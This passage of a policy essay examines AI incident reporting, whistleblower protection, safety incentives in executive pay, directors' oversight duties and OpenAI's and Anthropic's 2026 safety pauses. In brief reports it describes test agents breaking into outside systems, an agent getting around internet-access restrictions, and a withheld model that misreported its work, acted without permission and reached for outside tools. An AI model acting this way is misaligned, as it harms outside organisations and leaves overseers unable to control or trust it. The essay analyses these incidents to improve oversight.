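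Publishing an incident report early can show criminals a weakness that the victim hasn't fixed yet. OpenAI's reporting framework puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track" for this reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. It is fair to delay a public report in such cases, but the company should still tell the victim right away.

Legislators could treat different events as follows:

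| Event | Duty | Who hears first | Publication | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent enters or damages an outsider's system | Compulsory | The victim, then the regulator | After the victim has repaired the weakness | Lower fine for prompt notice; full damages |
| Near miss | Voluntary, except for major failures of control | A body that can't impose fines | Anonymised lessons | The report can't serve as evidence; the logs can |
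| User appears about to hurt someone | Compulsory if the threat is credible and imminent | Police | Yearly totals | No liability for a good-faith report |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also proposes an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. The agency could find the cause of an incident without deciding who is liable, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for American air crashes. Courts can't admit the board's conclusions about the cause of an accident as evidence in a claim for damages, so witnesses have less reason to treat its investigators as opponents.

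A regulator can estimate how many incidents it isn't hearing about by comparing developers' reports with victims' reports. Suppose developers report 30 break-ins in a year, victims independently report 20, and ten appear on both lists. Developers reported half of the incidents that victims reported. If they also reported half of all incidents, the total is about 60, of which 20 are on neither list. This estimate is probably too low, because developers and victims are both more likely to notice the same large incidents. If victims or journalists keep finding incidents that developers never reported, the reporting duty is failing.

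### Whether notification laws reduce harm

American data breach laws provide some evidence that compulsory notice helps. In 2003, states began requiring organisations to tell people when someone stole their personal information. People could then watch their accounts, and organisations had a new reason to prevent breaches because disclosing them would be embarrassing.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compares changes in identity theft in US states with and without a disclosure law. The comparison was possible because states adopted the laws at different times. The paper uses consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and adjusts for lasting differences between states and for national trends. The laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

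This is good evidence of a modest benefit. Many victims never complain to the commission, and a notice may prompt more of them to do so, in which case the number of complaints would understate the improvement. The study also can't show how much of the benefit came from better security at firms and how much from greater caution among consumers. An earlier version, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect, so the lack of a visible benefit in the first two years of an AI reporting law wouldn't be a good reason to abandon it.

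Nobody has measured the benefit for AI break-ins, but it could be more than 6% because the victim can often do more. A consumer whose details are already for sale can only watch for fraud, while a company that learns of a break-in can replace its passwords and close the weakness.

### Protecting and rewarding employees who report

Employees can reveal an incident that a firm has decided to hide. In the $40m example, with a $100m fine for concealment, the developer would hide the incident if it thought the chance of exposure was 20%, but would disclose it if potential whistleblowers raised that chance to 30%.

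SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and from using contracts to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the reporter monthly updates. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem while building a product may not qualify. An earlier draft would have covered contractors too.

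| Law or bill | Does it protect contractors? | Does it cover conduct that is dangerous but legal? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Yes, individual contractors | Yes, if the danger to the public is substantial and specific |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes | Generally no; it covers breaches of EU law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Yes | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |

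The gap for contractors matters because outside firms run many of the tests. Irregular, a testing company, supplied the environments in which Anthropic's agents reached the internet. SB 53 would not have protected an Irregular employee who warned the state about those environments.

The gap in protection for employees who report legal but dangerous conduct may matter more. Suppose an OpenAI employee had told a regulator in June that the company was testing hacking agents without its reasoning monitors. No rule clearly required the monitors, and a likely break-in at another company would not count as catastrophic. SB 53 would not clearly have protected the employee, even if they were right about the danger.

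Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It would let an employee who suffers retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employers couldn't make staff sign these rights away. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. New York's existing law covers both gaps without mentioning AI.

Firms may object that broad whistleblower protection would encourage staff to leak trade secrets or report every disagreement about safety. Legislators can limit both risks by protecting confidential reports to a regulator more strongly than statements to the press, and by protecting only staff who reasonably believe the danger is serious.

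Protection only limits what a whistleblower loses, so some laws also offer rewards. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1m. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where they can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

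A share of AI fines would be a poor reward at present for employees who report problems. Even 30% of California's $1m maximum fine is $300,000, which may be much less than an employee at a leading developer stands to lose in equity and future pay. A near miss may also lead to no fine at all. Legislators could instead fund fixed rewards through a levy on developers, and pay more for warnings given before anyone is hurt so that employees don't profit by waiting for an accident.

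## Carry the incentive to the people who decide inside the firm

The company pays damages, fines and insurance premiums, but a manager decides whether to delay a release for another month of tests. The company's losses affect that manager only through pay, promotion and the risk of being fired.

The developer with $100bn should spend $150m a year on the precaution because it saves $500m a year in expected damages. But suppose the head of the division that would pay for it gets a yearly bonus of 0.1% of the division's $1bn profit. The precaution would cut her bonus by $150,000 a year. She would lose her job and perhaps $5m in future pay if there were an accident, but the precaution lowers the yearly chance of one by only half a percentage point, so that protection is worth $25,000 a year to her. She turns the precaution down, and the company is $350m a year worse off on average. She would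 buy it only if she stood to lose at least $30m in an accident, which is more than most managers own.

Yearly targets seem to have this effect. A 2017 study of American workplaces by Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found higher injury rates at companies that only just met or beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. It also found signs that the companies that just reached their forecasts had cut spending and given staff more work.

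### Why a safety bonus can backfire

Paying managers for safety looks like the obvious correction, but it works only if the company can measure safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer and a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer can't see the effort, only imperfect measures of the results. With two tasks, the pay is:

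*b* + *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂

Here *b* is a fixed salary, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the measured results, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the bonuses per unit of each result. In the main version of the model, the strain on the worker depends on total effort, so time spent on one task makes the other more tiring. A higher bonus for the first task therefore draws effort away from the second.

The employer could raise the second bonus to match. But if luck strongly affects the second measurement, this makes the worker's pay less predictable, and a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. When the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, the compensation is ½*r*(*a*₁²*σ*₁² + *a*₂²*σ*₂²), where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the bonus rates, and *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² are the amounts of luck in the measurements. Doubling a bonus rate quadruples its part of this cost. When safety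 is very hard to measure, the employer may do best to weaken the bonus for the other task as well, or even to pay a fixed salary.

Suppose a product team has planned 20 days of safety tests and earns $10,000 for each day it launches early. If it cuts the tests to five days, it earns $150,000. The company makes an extra $300,000 from the early launch, but the chance of a $40m accident rises from 1% to 3%, which adds $800,000 of expected damages, so the company loses $500,000 on average. But 97% of the time there is no accident, and the team looks efficient.

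A bonus for each completed test might only lead the team to run many easy ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of teachers who drill pupils for standardised exams and neglect curiosity and writing. They suggest giving easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, and restricting what workers may do where bonuses would encourage the wrong behaviour. In an AI company, product engineers could keep their bonuses but be required to get approval from safety testers, who receive mostly fixed pay, before launching.

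The theory assumes that the employer wants both tasks done well. But a company that doesn't pay for harm to strangers may be happy for a team to cut its tests, so changing how employees are paid can't replace liability or regulation.

Competition for staff also pushes companies towards larger performance bonuses. In November 2026 Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, announced bigger stock awards for its best performers and formal discussions with those who fall short, according to Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'*. If managers there judge performance mainly by new features and sales, the model predicts that security will get less attention.

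### Microsoft's link between pay and security

Microsoft is the clearest example of a leading technology company linking executive pay to security. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a 2023 breach of its email service. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, then asked for a smaller cash bonus. Fortune (2024) reported that his total pay still rose by more than 60%, to $79m.

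The following year, security became a measure in Microsoft's executive pay for the first time, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before its annual meeting, gives the weights for the year to June 2025. They imply the following amounts for Nadella if he exactly met every target:

| What the pay depended on | Amount at target |
|---|---|
| Growth in Azure and similar cloud revenue | $17.5m |
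| Growth in other business cloud revenue | $17.5m |
| Growth in Xbox games revenue | $7.5m |
| Growth in other consumer revenue | $7.5m |
| Company revenue and operating profit | $5.25m |
| Nothing (fixed salary) | $2.5m |
| Security | $0.75m |
| Products and customers | $0.75m |
| Culture | $0.75m |

Xbox therefore counted for ten times as much as security. The directors gave Nadella 140% for security, which added $300,000 to the target amount. A score of zero would have cost him $750,000, or 1.25% of his $60m target pay. The next year his pay fell by about $6m to $90.6m, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the fall to weaker Xbox revenue.

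The directors justified the score mostly by effort, citing a security programme with the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. They also credited Nadella with measurable progress in areas such as detecting threats, but gave no figure for breaches or losses to outsiders. Weeks after the year ended, attackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations. One attack doesn't prove that the bonus failed, but a yearly score can easily miss harm that appears later.

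The link between pay and security may still help by showing staff that the board cares about security. But it is far too small to draw Nadella's attention away from growth, so a board copying it should also tie some of the stock award to security.

### Safety pay in other industries

Transocean owned the *Deepwater Horizon* rig, where an explosion killed 11 people in April 2010. Its safety measures counted the rate and potential severity of incidents across the whole company, so the next year it told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety and paid executives a large part of their safety bonus. The executives gave the bonus to the victims' families after a public outcry.

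BP made a similar mistake at its Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. The only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme was the rate of recorded injuries to workers. That rate reflects falls and cuts but gives managers very little information about the chance of an explosion. An AI company could do the same by paying bonuses for a low rate of harmful chatbot answers while its test agents have open routes to the internet.

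Safety pay can also lead people to hide injuries. In 1999 Glenn Pransky and three colleagues described a survey of workers at three American industrial plants whose managers wanted to reach zero reported injuries. Fewer than 5% of the workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but about 30% said they had lost time or had their duties restricted because of one. Their reasons for not reporting included fear of reprisals. The survey was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the underreporting came from the managers' goal.

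A 2012 review by the US Government Accountability Office found only two studies that tested whether safety incentive programmes change injury reporting, and neither found an effect. Several experts still told the office that rewarding low injury rates discourages workers from reporting injuries, so the risk seems real, though nobody has measured it well.

Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor found in a 2019 study that large American companies that linked executive pay to social and environmental goals went on to reduce their emissions and focus more on the long term. But these companies chose to link pay to those goals, and may already have been planning to improve.

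For AI, a bonus could depend on results in surprise shutdown drills, an auditor's tests and how quickly managers report problems, all scored by people outside the product team. It should never depend on having few incidents. If a company's reported incidents fall after it introduces a safety bonus but victims report as many as before, staff are probably hiding incidents.

### Clawbacks, budgets and the power to stop

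The table applies several levers to the division head, whose total target pay is $4m, including a $1m bonus. Without any of these levers, she gains $125,000 a year by skipping the precaution.

| Lever | Her yearly gain from skipping | Her decision |
|---|---|---|
| Security score worth 1.25% of her pay, which she loses entirely | $75,000 | Skips |
| Clawback of $3m in past bonuses after an accident | $110,000 | Skips |
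| Clawback of this year's bonus if an auditor finds the precaution missing (a one-in-four chance) | Loses $125,000 | Buys |
| Safety spending left out of the profit that sets her bonus | Loses $25,000 | Buys |
| Someone outside her division can refuse the release | Depends on that person | No longer hers alone |

A clawback lets a company take back pay it has already awarded, even from managers who have moved on. It has little effect when triggered by a rare accident, but works much better when triggered by a skipped procedure, which an auditor can find in any year.

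Most clawbacks of executive pay cover neither AI misuse nor harmful autonomous AI behaviour. American stock exchange rules require them only when a company has to correct its accounts. Microsoft's policy also covers misconduct, but that might not include an honest but reckless decision to shorten a test. Boards are also slow to act against colleagues. Wells Fargo's board took back or cancelled about $75m of pay in 2017 over fake customer accounts, but only after regulators had fined the bank and the scandal had become public.

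Managers can respond to a clawback by switching to practices it doesn't cover. Lilian Chan and three colleagues found in 2015 that companies that adopted clawbacks manipulated their accounts less but raised reported profits in other ways, such as cutting research spending. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this shift.

**A protected budget** is the cheapest measure in the table. If the $150m doesn't reduce the division's profit for bonus purposes, the division head has no reason to resist it. A company can evade the protection by relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work, or by providing the money but not the staff or computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to the team working on control of highly capable AI. Jan Leike, who helped lead that team, wrote when he resigned the next year that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough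 computing power. A board should therefore compare the computing time the safety staff used with what the budget promised them.

**Authority to stop a release or test** takes the decision away from the person whose bonus depends on going ahead. It does little if staff are afraid to use it. Workers on the *Deepwater Horizon* had the right to stop unsafe work, and none did so in time. OpenAI's rule is that staff should pause an activity unless they can quickly show the alarm is false, which helps because it makes stopping the normal choice. If a company logs many alarms in a year but no halts, the authority probably doesn't work in practice.

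**A separate reporting line** protects safety staff who object to a decision. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts, investigators found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding. The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs. An AI company could do the same by having its head of safety report to the chief executive or the board, who would also set that person's pay.

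Banks provide the best evidence for this arrangement. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, partly by comparing the chief risk officer's pay with the chief executive's. Banks that scored well before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. But more cautious banks may have chosen stronger risk officers, so their caution could explain some of the difference. The banks also bore these losses themselves, and a risk officer may work less hard to prevent harm to people outside the firm.

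**A board committee**, which the White House accord also requires, lets safety staff appeal to someone above the chief executive. But managers usually choose what the committee sees, and directors may share the executives' interest in growth. Microsoft, for example, pays its outside directors a basic $375,000 a year, $250,000 of it in shares. Since 2024, OpenAI's board has had a safety committee that can delay releases, but a power over releases wouldn't have stopped the July tests.

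### Directors' duty to watch for danger

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. Directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996, they can breach this duty by setting up no system for bringing serious risks to the board, or by having one and consciously ignoring what it reveals. The claimant must show bad faith, so ordinary carelessness isn't enough.

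*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed how a claimant can succeed at the first stage. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to pass warnings on. Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and had government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that this didn't show any oversight by the board, and let a shareholder's claim proceed. It stressed that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

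A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 Max had killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and hadn't regularly discussed it. The judge also let shareholders pursue a claim that directors had ignored the warning from the first crash. The case settled for $237.5m, which the directors' insurers paid.

For an AI developer, control of its agents is plausibly just as critical. The duty could require regular board discussion of misuse and harmful autonomous behaviour, a rule on which incidents must be reported to directors, and minutes showing how the directors responded. After the breach of Hugging Face, a claimant would want to know whether any of the warnings from May and June had reached OpenAI's board.

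Such claims rarely succeed. The *Caremark* judge called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a claimant, and courts still dismiss most of the claims early. A case against SolarWinds' directors is a close comparison for AI. Hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software and used it to break into customers' systems. The claimants said the full board had gone about two years without discussing cybersecurity. The judge dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the directors hadn't let the company break any cybersecurity law.

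Safety statutes would strengthen the directors' duty, because a board that knowingly lets its company ignore a legal requirement to monitor test agents is much easier to sue than one that merely accepts a large business risk.

Only shareholders can bring these claims, and any damages go to the company. If a developer never has to compensate the strangers it harms, its shareholders may have little loss to recover. The duty is effective at getting safety onto the board's agenda, but directors can satisfy it with a committee that meets regularly and changes nothing. Boeing set up a safety committee in 2019, and a panel still blew out of one of its aircraft in flight in January 2024.

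In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that senior executives, too, have a duty of oversight within their own areas. Shareholders could in principle sue the executive in charge of releasing models for breaching that duty.

### Prison and the loss of insurance

A prison sentence is harder to pass on to the company than a fine. Under American food law, prosecutors can convict an executive of a minor offence if the executive was responsible for a violation, without proving that the executive knew about it. Blue Bell's former chief executive, Paul Kruse, pleaded guilty to such an offence in 2023 and paid $100,000, after a jury failed to agree on more serious charges. After an explosion killed 29 miners, Don Blankenship, who ran the coal company Massey Energy, served a year in prison for conspiring to break mine safety rules. These sentences were light given the deaths involved,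 but a year in prison probably worries an executive more than a lost bonus.

The Hawley–Murphy bill would create a comparable threat for AI executives, though it could also discourage honest reporting.

Directors-and-officers insurance, which covers executives' legal costs and damages when someone sues them over their work, weakens personal liability. David Sacks, a member of the new White House task force on AI, has suggested this insurance could instead strengthen the White House accord. According to Hindustan Times, he said an insurer could in some circumstances cite a safety problem reported inside a company to deny executives cover.

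The threat of losing insurance cover could work, because an executive without it might have to pay for a lawyer and any damages personally. The idea is plausible, since insurers often exclude problems that executives knew about but didn't disclose when they bought the policy. But the threat could also lead executives to discourage written reports. The insurer should refuse cover only when executives received a report and failed to act within a set time. Policies could also require the company to keep every safety report, so that executives couldn't protect their cover by destroying one.

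### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some speed for safety in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its newest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, it stopped other training and testing that involved tools for its most capable models. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, although six months earlier it had dropped its formal pledge to pause. It also reassigned about 150 engineers as part of its work on alignment and security.

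These steps show that managers can stop expensive work when they want to. They are weaker evidence that the companies' normal controls work, because each followed an incident. At OpenAI, staff had seen warnings in May and June and let the tests continue. We can't tell from the timing why the companies acted. They may have feared lawsuits, new laws or lost customers, or the incidents may have convinced them that the danger was real.

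GPT-6.1 Astra is different because OpenAI acted before the model reached the public. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The launch had been days or weeks away, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by the Greek news site Reporter.gr, and the model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about what it had done, acted without permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe.

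In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explaining the decision. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that stays strictly within its limits may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle. Her public explanation doesn't show who made the decision. A safety team may have used a veto, the chief executive may have overruled a product team, or everyone may have agreed.

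The decision was probably embarrassing, since it came a day before OpenAI's yearly developer conference, but it may not have been very expensive. OpenAI had released two other models the week before and said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

The faults would also have annoyed paying customers, who don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. Commercial self-interest could therefore explain the decision without any special concern for strangers. Jain said that OpenAI wants development inside the company to be safe too, but has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. The July damage came mostly from a research model that OpenAI never planned to ship.

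A company would give much stronger evidence by halting profitable work over a danger that customers would never notice and no outsider knew about. Boards and embedded evaluators can look for such decisions in the company's records. They should ask who proposed each halt, who objected, who could have overruled it and whether anyone lost a bonus because a launch was delayed. Outsiders may learn more if OpenAI and Anthropic go ahead with their planned stock market listings, because US law would then require them to publish how they pay their top executives.
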